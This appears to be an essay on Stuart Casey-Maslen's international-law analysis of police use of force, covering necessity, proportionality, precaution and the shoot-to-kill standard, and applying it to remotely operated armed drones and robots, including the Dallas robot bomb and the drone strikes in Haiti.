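# Stuart Casey-Maslen on police use of force and armed drones and robots in law enforcement

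## Casey-Maslen's three tests for police force: necessity, proportionality and precaution

Stuart Casey-Maslen is an international lawyer who writes about weapons, policing and the right to life. In 2012 he was Head of Research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, specialising in weapons law, and by 2016 he was an honorary professor in the law faculty of the University of Pretoria. From 2014 he worked with Christof Heyns, also of Pretoria, who was then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. The rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. Casey-Maslen's chapter *Police use of force*, in a memorial volume for Heyns, describes a website that the two men set up with Thomas Probert to record and grade every country's law on police force.

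Casey-Maslen discusses force, and the machines that might apply it, in five main texts. Casey-Maslen (2012), in *Pandora's box*, examined drone strikes under the rules on when one state may attack another, the rules on fighting in war, and human rights law. Casey-Maslen (2016), in a short guide called *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, set out when police may use force and suggested how the Human Rights Council could press states to comply. His fullest treatment of policing is *Police use of force under international law* (2017), written with Sean Connolly, an intelligence analyst. It covers firearms, "less-lethal" weapons such as tear gas and Tasers, protests, prisons, counterterrorism, private security and piracy. *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* (2018), which he wrote with Maziar Homayounnejad, Hilary Stauffer and Nathalie Weizmann,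 covers the manufacture, transfer and use of armed drones, as well as weapons whose software picks the target. Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021), in *Autonomous Use of Force*, ask whether force without a human decision is compatible with the right to life.

### Why policing has its own rules

In an armed conflict, soldiers may in principle attack members of the enemy's fighting forces at any time, even if they expect to kill civilians nearby, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call this fighting the conduct of hostilities, and international humanitarian law governs it. Police officers instead deal with bystanders, people in distress, and suspects whom no court has yet convicted. Casey-Maslen therefore starts from a much stricter position for policing, which he takes from Philip Alston, an earlier Special Rapporteur: the state may kill only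 to protect life, and only when nothing else, such as capture, would remove the threat.

Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, cited an estimate that law enforcement officials killed 21,000 people in 2011, about one in every 25 violent deaths worldwide. The figure includes both lawful and unlawful killings.

Which rules apply depends on the job someone is doing, not the uniform they wear. The UN's standards define law enforcement officials as all those who exercise police powers, especially arrest and detention, and expressly include soldiers and state security forces who do so. Casey-Maslen adds that the policing rules continue to apply in an armed conflict, so a soldier who arrests a looter during a civil war must follow them. Otherwise, a government could escape the rules by sending in the army.

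Private guards come under the same rules when the state has delegated police powers to their company. The rules apply less directly to guards who work under an ordinary private contract. National law binds them, and Casey-Maslen relies on Heyns's view that states must write the international standards into that law. He thought the question needed more work at the UN.

### Where the rules come from, and whom they bind

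The main worldwide treaty on this subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids states to take life "arbitrarily" but does not define the word. More detailed rules come from two documents that are not treaties. The UN General Assembly adopted the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials in 1979 and recommended that governments consider using it in their national law or practice. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. The General Assembly welcomed them that December, without a vote, and invited governments to respect them. Neither the recommendation nor the invitation created legal duties. Heyns calls both texts "soft law" but adds that they are widely accepted as authoritative.

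Casey-Maslen argues that a binding international "law of law enforcement" now governs policing. It is built from custom (what states generally do because they accept it as law) and general principles of law (roughly, principles that legal systems share), which are both sources of international law alongside treaties. His evidence comes largely from courts. The European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights have both cited the Basic Principles as authoritative statements of the international rules, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, was drafting a text that told police to comply with them. He concludes that necessity, proportionality and precaution bind every state as general principles of law.

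This has considerable force for states under the jurisdiction of one of those two courts. The judges apply a binding treaty right to life and use the Basic Principles to work out what it requires, so a state that loses such a case cannot object that the Principles were only a recommendation.

The argument is weaker for everyone else. Casey-Maslen notes that the United States took no part in the Havana congress and that its Supreme Court, in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), set a looser standard for deadly force. If custom and general principles depend on what states do and what their laws have in common, national laws are also a problem for his argument. Heyns examined the legislation of 146 countries and found that it often stated necessity and proportionality too weakly or omitted one or both. He read only statutes, so court rulings and police orders may fill some of the gaps. But Casey-Maslen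 wrote years later that most states had yet to improve their laws, and that some former colonies still let police use "as much force as is necessary", with the officer deciding how much that is.

A reasonable reply is that states that break these rules seldom claim a right to use unnecessary force, and they keep endorsing the standards when asked. In July 2021 the Human Rights Council recommended, again without a vote, that countries bring their laws into line with the Basic Principles. This evidence supports the general tests more strongly than it supports every sentence of the 1990 text. Casey-Maslen himself thinks the text's provisions on public assemblies fall short of current human rights law.

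Reviewing the 2017 book for the *International Criminal Justice Review*, Andreescu (2021) called it well researched and of notable practical relevance, and praised its choice of case studies on firearms and less-lethal weapons. But Andreescu thought the book could have expanded a section that uses three countries to show how social and cultural context affects the reading of the law. The section leaves readers to work out for themselves why police in some places hold back and in others shoot. This is a fair complaint about a book on rules that are supposed to apply everywhere, though it concerns why police behave differently more than what the law requires of them.

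### Necessity

The necessity test has three parts, and force that fails any one of them is unlawful.

Officers must try non-violent means first when these have a chance of working. Casey-Maslen lists persuasion, negotiation and mediation, backed by the authority that comes with the job. More controversially, he suggests that an officer may have to wait for the right resources to arrive, for instance before arresting someone who is mentally ill.

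Any force must also serve a legitimate policing purpose, such as preventing a crime or making a lawful arrest. Officers may not use force to punish, take revenge or discriminate, or against a person who offers no resistance. Even gentle force fails this requirement if it is used to make an unlawful arrest.

Under the last part, officers may use only the minimum force reasonably necessary in the circumstances, in keeping with the resistance they meet, and they must stop once the need has passed. For example, even if officers could lawfully strike a man while he was struggling, they may not strike him once he is in handcuffs.

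Casey-Maslen illustrates this with *Suarez de Guerrero v. Colombia*, in which Colombian police shot dead a group of people they suspected of a kidnapping some days earlier. The Human Rights Committee (1982) found that the police had apparently given no warning and no chance to surrender. Nothing showed that they had fired to defend themselves or others, or had needed to fire to make an arrest or prevent an escape. Forensic evidence showed that the police had shot María Fanny Suárez de Guerrero several more times after she had died of a heart attack. The Committee also pointed out that the dead were only suspects and that the killings had deprived them of every protection of a trial. It held that Colombia had arbitrarily deprived Suárez de Guerrero of her life.

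The Committee called the police action "disproportionate to the requirements of law enforcement", while Casey-Maslen files the case under necessity. His classification is clearer, because the police could have tried to arrest these people and did not. But tribunals use these labels more loosely than his scheme suggests, so a reader has to look at what the tribunal objected to.

### Proportionality

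Force that passes the necessity test must also be proportionate. If the harm it threatens is too great for the officer's aim, the officer may not use it, even if nothing milder will work. Heyns pictures necessity as a ladder, which officers climb one rung at a time as lesser measures fail, and proportionality as the limit on how high they may go.

Casey-Maslen says that the proportionality test is much misunderstood, and he names two mistakes. One is to confuse it with the duty to use minimum force, which belongs to necessity. The other is to think that officers must match the suspect's means of attack, answering fists with fists or a knife with a knife. The test also differs from proportionality in armed conflict, which compares harm to civilians with military advantage, because in policing the harm to the suspect's own life and body must be weighed.

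His standard example is the unarmed thief who is getting away. Suppose that only a bullet will stop the thief. Shooting is then necessary in the strict sense, and it is still unlawful, because police may not risk killing someone to recover property or secure an arrest for theft. Potentially deadly force, Casey-Maslen writes, is only for saving "human life or limb". (Firearms have further rules of their own.)

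In *Nachova v. Bulgaria*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of two fugitives. According to *Nachova and Others v Bulgaria* (2005), a notice from the European Roma Rights Centre, military police shot dead two Roma conscripts in July 1996 after they ran away from an army construction crew. The men were known to be unarmed and not dangerous, and they were shot with an automatic weapon, in daylight, in a largely Roma neighbourhood. The passage that Casey-Maslen takes from the judgment rules out shooting an escaping suspect who poses no threat to life, even if the police lose their chance of an arrest. The law therefore accepts that some guilty people will get away.

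### Precaution

Necessity and proportionality apply at the moment an officer uses force, while precaution applies earlier and mainly to the people in charge. The state must plan, equip and run its police operations to keep the risk of death and injury as low as it can. Casey-Maslen includes protective equipment in this duty. If a police force sends officers out without shields, helmets or vests, and they predictably end up using excessive force, the state may have broken the law when it failed to equip them.

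The leading case is *McCann v. United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court in 1995. Three members of the Irish Republican Army had travelled to Gibraltar to place a bomb. According to Casey-Maslen, the British security forces knew who they were and watched them enter the territory, but did not arrest them then. The government argued that a later arrest would have allowed it to convict them and imprison them for much longer. Soldiers then shot all three dead, mistakenly believing that they were about to set off an explosion.

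The judges found that the soldiers' shooting did not in itself violate the right to life, because a mistaken belief can justify force if the person holds it honestly and for good reasons. *The general principles of use of force in law enforcement*, a teaching text from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), also sets out this rule from the judgment. The judges did find a violation in the control and organisation of the operation. The Court said it had to examine whether the authorities had planned the operation to minimise recourse to lethal force "to the greatest extent possible". A British government member derided the European Convention on Human Rights as a terrorists' charter. By 2011, Casey-Maslen notes, the police firearms manual for England and Wales was citing *McCann* as the source of its own planning rule.

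In that later chapter he counts five principles, adding legality (national law must authorise the force and must itself meet international standards) and accountability (the state must investigate suspicious deaths and prosecute where there is evidence of a crime). These two concern the law in place before an encounter and the state's response afterwards, while the original three apply to how police carry out the encounter.

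### One arrest under all three tests

A use of force can pass one of these tests and fail another, as an invented case shows. A man walks out of a shop with a stolen laptop. An officer shouts at him to stop, but he runs. She grabs his sleeve, and he pulls free. Grabbing him was a lawful use of force because she had a proper purpose, shouting had not worked, and a tug on the arm is not too much for a theft. Then he starts to climb a fence. She is out of breath, no colleague is near, nobody knows his name, and only her pistol will stop him. Assume that a single shot to the leg would be enough. That shot passes the necessity test because nothing less will work. It fails the proportionality test because he is unarmed and threatens nobody, and a bullet in the leg can kill, so she has to let him go.

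Detectives later identify him from the shop's camera. His file shows that he keeps a knife at home, has twice panicked when police cornered him, and leaves for work at seven every morning. Their commander still sends two officers to his one-room flat at three in the morning, with pistols but no shields and no training in negotiation. They break the door open. He lunges at one of them with the knife, at arm's length, and the other shoots him dead. The shot meets the tests of necessity and proportionality, because the first officer's life was at stake and no lesser force would have saved it at that moment. If Casey-Maslen is right that officers must sometimes wait for resources, one could argue that the pair should have stayed outside until shields arrived. The plan fails the precaution test either way, because the commander could have had the man arrested on the pavement at seven, away from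 the knife. On the reasoning in *McCann*, the state has violated his right to life even though the officer who fired did nothing unlawful.

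## When police may shoot to stop and when they may shoot to kill

The three tests apply to every kind of force. For firearms, the Basic Principles add a stricter rule, Principle 9. Its first sentence lists the situations in which an officer may shoot to stop someone without intending to kill them. Its last sentence sets a higher standard for shots that the officer intends to be fatal. Casey-Maslen complains that commentators have sometimes misunderstood these rules.

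### Four situations for shooting to stop

On his reading, an officer may shoot to stop:

- in self-defence, or to defend others, against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life;
- to arrest someone who presents that danger and is resisting;
- to prevent such a person from escaping.

In all four cases, the officer may fire only if less extreme means have failed or will fail. None of them covers protecting property, and Casey-Maslen criticises Turkish legislation of 2015 that let police shoot to protect it when nobody's life was in danger. He also thinks that "use" of a firearm probably includes brandishing it. If so, an officer who points a pistol at a shoplifter breaks the rule. He argues that officers should never set a gun to fire automatically, because they must be able to justify every use of force.

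The first situation is the usual one. The attacker need not have a gun, because a knife, an iron bar, a car or a chokehold can also threaten death. Casey-Maslen would limit "serious injury" to injuries that could kill, though he accepts that rape may also be enough. UNODC's *The use of firearms*, a teaching text that largely follows his account, quotes a wider definition from the US border force that includes serious disfigurement. Under the American definition, but not Casey-Maslen's, an officer could shoot a man who means to scar someone's face but is unlikely to kill.

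### How soon is imminent?

An imminent threat is one that a person is about to carry out. Heyns put the limit at "a matter of seconds, not hours". In 2016 Casey-Maslen suggested that it might be only a second, or even a split second, and asked the UN to settle the point. A split second seems too short, because an officer needs time to see a knife, decide and fire, and a man with a knife can cross a small room in a second or two. In his later chapter in memory of Heyns, Casey-Maslen calls the "seconds, not hours" formula the correct test and does not repeat the shorter limit.

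### A grave threat that is not imminent

The word "imminent" appears only in the first of the four situations. Casey-Maslen concludes that in the other three, police may sometimes fire at a person whose threat to life is grave but not yet imminent. He admits that this is contentious and says that a threat of serious injury is not enough. The officer must also have no feasible alternative and must not intend to kill.

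Some lawyers read an imminence requirement into the condition that less extreme means must be insufficient, presumably because police who have hours to act can nearly always do something else. Casey-Maslen calls this unpersuasive but gives no reason. Others hold that the last three situations no longer reflect international law. He replies that Belgium and France would then have broken the law in some of their recent policing or counterterrorism operations. This reply is weak, because the two governments may have broken it. It has some force only because customary law depends partly on what states do.

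The wording of the Basic Principles helps him more. If every shot required an imminent threat, the last three situations would add almost nothing to the first. Principle 16, on prisoners, also allows firearms against an immediate threat *or* to prevent the escape of a prisoner who presents the danger described in Principle 9, so the drafters listed escape as a separate ground twice. But when Casey-Maslen restates the rules on arrest and escape, he describes a suspect who is "about to commit" a particularly serious crime. This weakens his case, because those words are not in the original and sound much like imminence.

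His first example is a serial killer who escapes from a high-security prison. Suppose a guard sees the man drop from the outer wall, unarmed, with nobody near him. Shooting him might be justified because he will probably kill again, and letting him go shifts the risk to a stranger. But police may have days to recapture him, and nobody can say whom he will attack, or when. Casey-Maslen also says that his exception does not allow police to shoot criminal suspects in the back, but a fleeing man usually has his back to the guard.

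His other example is a driver who runs a roadblock when police fear a terrorist attack. The police know much less in this case, and the driver may be a bomber or may be drunk. If he steers at officers or a crowd, the threat is imminent and the exception is unnecessary, but if he merely drives on, police who shoot are acting only on suspicion. Casey-Maslen himself quotes a 2013 review of the US border force that recommended banning shots at vehicles unless someone inside was using deadly force other than the vehicle.

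He cites only one decision for the exception, *M.D. v. Turkey* (1997), by the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened complaints for the European Court. Turkish police had detained a suspected member of the PKK, an armed Kurdish group, who confessed to hiding guns and explosives in a cave. In October 1994 they took him to find it. He ran while officers were searching for landmines near the Iraqi border. They called on him to surrender, and when he kept running, they shot him in the foot. He complained that they had violated his right to security of person, but the Commission rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

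The decision gives Casey-Maslen little support. The Commission asked whether the shooting was "arbitrary or unreasonable". It pointed to the call to surrender, the apparent lack of intention to kill, the medical care afterwards, and a Turkish law that let police fire on a detainee who tried to escape. It made no finding that the man threatened anyone's life. A test this loose could also excuse shooting an unarmed thief who ran from custody. The European Court ruled out such shootings in *Nachova* eight years later.

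The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* on the right to life, still a draft in 2016 and adopted in 2018, contradicts his position. Under paragraph 12, police should use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury "from an imminent threat". They may not use it to stop a suspect or convict from escaping custody unless that person poses a "serious and imminent threat" to others. This rules out shooting the serial killer at the prison wall. The Committee cites Principle 9, so it evidently reads all of that principle as requiring an imminent threat.

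A general comment does not bind states as a treaty does. A defender of Casey-Maslen could also note that, under paragraph 13, police should comply with the Basic Principles, which still contain the three disputed situations. But other UN texts also tend to support paragraph 12. In a 2014 resolution on protests, the Human Rights Council allowed lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. Heyns also required an immediate threat for potentially lethal force, and he left out the three situations when he quoted Principle 9. A police force that wants to stay within the Covenant would be unwise to rely on the exception.

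It is unclear whether Casey-Maslen still holds his 2016 view. In the memorial chapter, he writes that firearms may be lawful against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, cites paragraph 12, and does not mention the exception. But a tribute to Heyns was not a natural place to argue for it, so the omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. On policinglaw.info, his website with Heyns and Probert, the reports on national laws still recognise a second ground for firing, "a grave and proximate threat to life". The report on France criticises a 2017 law that lets police shoot in other situations as well. The risk that an escaped killer will strike again at some unknown time does not seem to be "proximate", so this ground is probably narrower than the 2016 exception.

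American law is looser than any of these versions. In *Tennessee v. Garner*, a police officer shot an unarmed 15-year-old boy in the back of the head as he fled a suspected burglary with money and jewellery worth ten dollars. The Supreme Court said that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm. Probable cause to believe that he has committed a violent crime can also be enough. Officers must give a warning where feasible. The Court did not require the threat to be imminent, and it did not distinguish shooting to stop from shooting to kill.

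In his 2012 article, Casey-Maslen contrasts *Garner* with the higher standard for intentional killing. His own exception for shooting to stop is closer to *Garner*. Both *Garner* and his exception would let the guard fire at the escaping serial killer, but they differ over a man who robs a shop at gunpoint, drops the gun and runs. Under *Garner*, the robbery itself can justify shooting him, while Casey-Maslen would allow it only if the man still posed a grave threat to life.

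The Supreme Court returned to police shootings in May 2025, in *Barnes v. Felix*. According to policinglaw.info's *US Supreme Court looks at the total of the circumstances* (2025), the Court moved from assessing only the threat at the moment of force to assessing the "totality of the circumstances". This may bring American law closer to the duty of precaution, since judges can consider how an officer came to be in danger. The ruling does not settle how imminent a threat must be.

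### Shooting to kill

Under the last sentence of Principle 9, police may use firearms with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns called this the "protect life" principle, under which the state may take a life intentionally only to save another. Casey-Maslen applies the same standard to drone strikes outside armed conflict. For intentional killing, he allows no exception to the requirement that the threat be imminent, and paragraph 12 also requires imminence. He gives two cases that meet the standard, a suicide bomber about to detonate a bomb in a busy railway station and a hostage-taker who is about to kill. The officer must honestly believe that the suspect is about to kill. A hostage-taker who is still negotiating, with his gun on the table, would not yet meet the standard.

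Casey-Maslen points out that the Spanish text of the Basic Principles mistranslates this sentence. The English and French versions restrict shooting with intent to kill, while the Spanish version restricts any intentional use of lethal weapons. Nearly every shot a police officer fires is intentional, so the Spanish text, read literally, applies the higher standard even to a shot at the leg and leaves the separate rules on shooting to stop with almost no effect. An officer who relied on it might conclude that she could not fire to prevent a rape unless the victim's life was also in danger.

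In Casey-Maslen's view, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights made the opposite mistake. It cited Principle 9 when it said that police may use lethal force against an imminent threat of serious injury, but Principle 9 allows only shooting to stop in that situation. He accuses the legal scholars Nils Melzer and Noam Lubell of similar errors. He is right about the text, and the Human Rights Committee also kept the two standards apart in paragraph 12. But the practical difference is small if "serious injury" covers only injuries that could kill, as he argued in 2016, because someone who threatens such an injury nearly always threatens life as well.

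A bigger difficulty is that shots meant to stop people often kill them. According to The Week's *The rules for armed police in the UK*, British officers should aim for the torso when possible and fire only to prevent a "real and immediate threat to life". A bullet in the chest can kill even if the officer meant only to stop the person. Heyns therefore wanted the law to treat every use of a firearm against a person as at least potentially lethal. This counts against Casey-Maslen's exception for threats that are not imminent. He defends it partly by arguing that the officer does not mean to kill, but a guard who aims at an escaping prisoner's torso may well kill him for a crime he has not begun.

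### The killing of Jean Charles de Menezes

Police may see no way to stop a suicide bomber except by killing them. London's Metropolitan Police adopted a policy for such cases in 2002, codenamed Operation Kratos. Lord Stevens, then its commissioner, had sent teams to Israel and other countries that had suffered suicide bombings. The teams concluded that officers could stop a bomber only by destroying his brain instantly. Until then, officers had usually fired two shots at the body. Stevens's successor, Sir Ian Blair, explained that a shot to the chest would probably set off the bomb, and the police avoided Tasers for a similar reason.

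Casey-Maslen argues that this policy clearly meets the higher standard, because a suicide bomber threatens death and the threat is likely to be imminent. The imminence is less certain than the threat of death, since a bomber on his way to a station may be ten minutes from his target, but he could also detonate the bomb at any moment. If police must assume that he will, a limit measured in seconds hardly restrains them.

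In July 2005, Metropolitan Police officers mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, who was unarmed, for a suicide bomber and shot him seven times at point-blank range. Casey-Maslen says the case shows that fatal mistakes can happen even when police keep a suspect under round-the-clock surveillance. Lord Stevens acknowledged the chance of error but defended the policy.

Killing de Menezes would have met the standard if he had been about to detonate a bomb, but he threatened nobody. The last sentence of Principle 9 does not specify how sure officers must be that they have the right man. Shooting without warning also leaves little room to correct a mistake. A warning would give a real bomber time to detonate, but an innocent man needs one to show that he is unarmed.

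Under *McCann*, an officer's mistaken belief must be reasonable as well as honest. British police misconduct hearings may come to apply a weaker test. The Justice Gap's *New rules for police use of force ‘undermine the rule of law’* reports a government announcement that these hearings will consider whether an officer had an "honest belief" that force was necessary. A panel that does not also ask whether the officer had good reasons for that belief could clear someone whose shooting violated the right to life under *McCann*.

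## Armed drones and robots under an officer's remote control

Casey-Maslen applies the shoot-to-kill standard to missiles fired from the air as well as to police pistols. Most of his reasoning is in his 2012 article *Pandora's box*, which deals mainly with American strikes on suspected terrorists in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. Companies have since offered police much smaller machines that carry Tasers, pepper spray or shotguns, and his rules apply differently depending on the weapon.

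### The case against drone strikes

Casey-Maslen argues that when a state kills someone outside the conduct of hostilities, the rules of policing apply and the lawfulness of the killing depends on human rights law. Because a state that launches a drone strike intends to kill, the strike must be strictly unavoidable to protect life, and the threat to life must be imminent.

The exceptions to the imminence requirement in Casey-Maslen's 2016 guide cover only shooting to stop, so they cannot justify a drone strike. For example, even if a guard may shoot to stop a serial killer escaping from prison, the state may not fire a missile at him from a drone.

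Casey-Maslen supports his argument with a 2010 study in which Philip Alston concluded that targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict is "almost never likely to be legal". Alston thought such a killing especially hard to justify on territory that the state controls, presumably because its police can usually make an arrest there. He added that killing anyone other than the target, such as a relative, is an arbitrary deprivation of life, for which the state may be responsible and individuals may be prosecuted.

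### Is a strike abroad policing?

The United States rejects the first premise. In a speech in March 2012, Attorney General Eric Holder defended strikes on senior Al-Qaeda leaders who were American citizens. He said such a strike required an imminent threat and no feasible chance of capture, which are conditions for police use of force, but also that it would follow "law of war principles". Casey-Maslen objects that Holder combined two bodies of law without showing that the strikes were part of an armed conflict. In his view, nobody becomes a fighter merely by sharing a violent ideology or supporting it indirectly. He applies the same reasoning to some fifty Afghan drug lords whom the Pentagon reportedly added to its target list in 2009. He argues that drone strikes on them would be unlawful because, although they may have financed the Taliban, they were criminals who took no direct part in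 the fighting.

Gaggioli (2015), in *Lethal Force and Drones*, describes a wider disagreement about where the law of armed conflict applies. Some lawyers think it applies to a fighter in any country. Gaggioli, like the International Committee of the Red Cross, where she once worked as a legal adviser, limits it to the territory of the warring parties. States also disagree about whether human rights treaties bind them abroad. The United States has long denied that the Covenant does. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a complaint about NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station because the victims were outside the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. The court later softened this position. Gaggioli argues that any force a state uses must comply with either the law of armed conflict or human rights law, since otherwise some killings would fall under no rules.

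These disputes make the first premise contestable for a strike in Yemen, but they hardly affect a police force at home. No one doubts that human rights law binds a state on its own territory, and the law of armed conflict is relevant there only during a war. Gaggioli places operations against ordinary drug gangs under the policing rules even during a war, provided the gangs are not parties to the conflict.

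### Imminence and bystanders

Gaggioli accepts the rest of the argument and explains why so few strikes could pass the test. If officials put a man on a target list weeks in advance, it is doubtful that he poses a threat only seconds away when the missile arrives. Membership of a dangerous group is not enough either, because the test concerns what the individual is doing. In her example, police may have to shoot a hired killer to prevent a murder, but they are not allowed to shoot the client who paid him, unless perhaps the client violently resists arrest. Many of the planners and financiers whom states want to kill are in a similar position to the client.

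Gaggioli makes a narrow exception for cases where nobody controls the area and no one could reach the suspect before he attacked. A state might then plan a strike without planning an arrest. If a man in such a place were about to launch a rocket at a town and a drone were already overhead, a strike could meet the shoot-to-kill standard, though she thinks states will rarely be able to order one so late.

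Gaggioli is less strict than Alston about bystanders. She notes that human rights courts have occasionally accepted unforeseen deaths, and cites *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus*, in which police who stormed a flat killed a hostage as well as the man holding her. Her account fits the case law better, since under Alston's rule the state would be at fault even for a death it had taken every care to avoid. The difference matters more for a single bullet than for a large missile fired into a town, where deaths nearby are easy to foresee.

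### Drones that carry a rifle or a Taser

Drone strikes with missiles, the kind Casey-Maslen had in mind, are intentional lethal force. Gaggioli calls such a strike lethal "by definition", so a state must show that force the suspect might have survived would also have failed. But Casey-Maslen calls drones "only platforms", and an operator using a different weapon may not intend to kill.

Heyns described several such machines in 2014, including the Shadowhawk, an American drone that could carry a shotgun, grenade launchers or a long-range Taser. An officer who fires a drone's gun at an attacker may, like an officer on the ground, be trying to stop him. The ordinary firearms rule would then apply, and a threat of serious injury, not only of death, could justify firing. If the operator aims at the head in order to kill, the higher standard applies. Heyns's view that every firearm is at least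 potentially lethal applies equally to a gun on a drone.

If a rifle on a drone can be used to shoot to stop, Casey-Maslen's exception for grave but distant threats might allow an operator to fire at the escaping serial killer, which the missile argument had ruled out. Heyns lists prison escapees among the people against whom police might use unmanned weapons. But the exception also requires that there be no feasible alternative, and a drone close enough to shoot a man can usually follow him while officers catch up. The operator would have to choose between shooting him and losing him only if the drone's battery was failing or there was a forest nearby.

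Intent is less of a concern with a Taser, because police use it to incapacitate. It can still kill, and Heyns warns against using one on a person standing on a wall, who may fall. In 2014, the UN Committee against Torture told Australia to use Tasers only as a substitute for lethal weapons, when there is a real and immediate threat to life or risk of serious injury, and to consider abolishing them. Casey-Maslen replies that human rights law does not require abolition. But if states adopted the Committee's limit, police could rarely use a Taser drone unless they could already use a gun.

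### What distance changes

An officer who controls a weapon from another street is in no danger, so she cannot claim self-defence and can fire only to protect someone else. Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, considers whether this makes force less likely. Police sometimes shoot a man who reaches for his phone because they fear he is reaching for a gun. A remote operator can warn him through a loudspeaker and wait to see what he takes out.

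Some evidence suggests that officers use less force when they are safer. Enemark cites a drastic reduction in force in Northern Ireland after police received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. Casey-Maslen counts shields as part of the duty of precaution, and one could argue that drones belong there too because they also protect officers.

The comparison fails when an arrest is possible. An officer behind a shield can still talk to a suspect face to face, hold his arm or handcuff him. A drone can do none of this, so its operator's mildest physical force may be a Taser dart or a rubber bullet. Heyns also objects that unmanned systems generally do not allow for capture. Necessity depends on what lesser means the police had, and a police force that sends only a drone has given up most of them before the encounter begins. It could then truthfully say that nothing milder was available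 when the drone fired. The principle of precaution prevents this from becoming an excuse, because it also covers the commander's decision to send no officers.

The operator may also misjudge what is happening. Heyns points out that police must consider a suspect's intentions far more carefully than soldiers must consider an enemy's, but a camera may miss signs of fear, confusion or surrender. Jay Stanley, whom Enemark quotes, expects remote officers to make worse judgements and use excessive force more often. American law could make the operator's distance a practical problem for police, because the Supreme Court said in *Graham v. Connor* that judges must assess force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene". On a strict reading, an officer elsewhere could not rely on that standard.

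Enemark thinks that sending up an armed drone would probably be necessary and proportionate if a lone sniper in a tall building were firing into a crowd and no bystander were near him. A shot from directly above may be less likely to pass through the sniper and hit someone else, though it could ricochet off a hard floor. Enemark thinks an officer on the scene is better placed to deal with a hostage-taker surrounded by captives, or a suspected bomber in a crowd. She can negotiate, watch the suspect closely and accept a surrender at once.

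There is little evidence about how distance affects police operators. *'Drones for good'*, a qualitative study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that officers felt removed from "real" operations and from their core task of serving and protecting people, but remained strongly committed to the values of the job. This suggests distance may change how officers feel about their work, but does not show that they would shoot more readily.

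The two sides of this argument are easier to reconcile than they seem. Remote control is useful mostly because the operator is safe and has more time, and dangerous mostly because no officers are at the scene. A commander can keep much of the benefit by using the drone to watch and warn while officers wait nearby to make an arrest. Heyns adds that better technology brings greater responsibility. Police have less excuse for firing early once they can see a suspect from safety and have time to wait.

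### The Dallas robot bomb

On 8 July 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled robot to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot five police officers dead. Officers cornered him in a college building, negotiated with him and exchanged fire. They then attached C-4 to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him and detonated the explosive. Oliver Davis, in *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of domestic paramilitary policing*, calls this the first known use of a "killer drone" by police in the United States, though the robot moved on the ground.

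The bomb was plainly intentional lethal force, so Casey-Maslen's higher standard applies. Protecting life was a legitimate purpose, and the police had tried to negotiate. The difficult part of the necessity test is whether they could have waited. Police chief David Brown said the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. That is a good reason not to storm the building, but it does not show that they couldn't stay behind cover and keep talking. If Johnson could no longer hit anyone from where he was, killing him was not strictly unavoidable.

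Whether the threat was imminent depends on the same fact. Preparing a bomb and driving a robot to a gunman takes much longer than a few seconds, which suggests that the police were not responding to an attack about to happen. A defender could answer that imminence matters when the bomb detonates, not when the planning starts, just as police marksmen may spend an hour getting into position before a hostage-taker raises his gun. This holds only if Johnson was about to fire at someone he could hit when the bomb went off. He said he wanted to kill more officers, which shows his intent but not that he had the chance.

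On Casey-Maslen's account, whether the bombing was necessary depends on whether Johnson still had a line of fire, but it was probably proportionate. Johnson had already killed five people, and his life was weighed against the lives of others. An explosion is harder to confine than a bullet, but this one killed nobody else. On precaution, the police had to improvise with a robot built for bomb disposal. Under Casey-Maslen's duty to plan and equip, an investigator would ask whether the department could have fitted it with tear gas or another less-lethal weapon, and whether anyone had considered this before the emergency.

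In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots armed with explosives when there was an imminent risk to life and other options would not work. After protests, it reversed the decision a week later. The policy's wording was fairly close to the shoot-to-kill standard, but it left open the question from the Dallas case of how a threat can remain imminent while officers prepare a robot.

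### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti has used such weapons on a much larger scale. Since March 2025 its authorities, with help from a private security company, have sent small explosive drones against the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The strikes had killed hundreds of people by that autumn, including children. In October 2025 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said most of the strikes were probably unlawful under human rights law.

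Casey-Maslen's rules lead to the same conclusion if the operations are policing. The police may not kill a gang leader at home or at a party unless he is about to kill someone, even if he is responsible for many murders. A drone that explodes in a crowded neighbourhood also endangers bystanders. The government can point out that its police cannot safely enter many of these areas, which matters because Gaggioli's narrow exception depends on a lack of control. But she also requires that nobody could arrest the suspect before his particular threat materialised, and a general inability to arrest gang members does not meet that condition.

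If the gangs are organised enough and the fighting is intense enough to amount to an armed conflict, the more permissive rules on hostilities would govern attacks on the gangs' fighters. Those rules would still protect civilians, and a gang's lookouts, relatives and extortion victims do not become fighters just because they live under its control.

Using a contractor also raises the question, which Casey-Maslen asked in 2012, of who should answer for an unlawful strike: the operator, the spotters on the ground, the people who chose the target or the lawyer who approved it. Gaggioli notes that it may be hard even to establish who was flying an unmanned aircraft. Even if the policing rules bind the company, investigators must find out who gave the order.

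### Less-lethal weapons on drones

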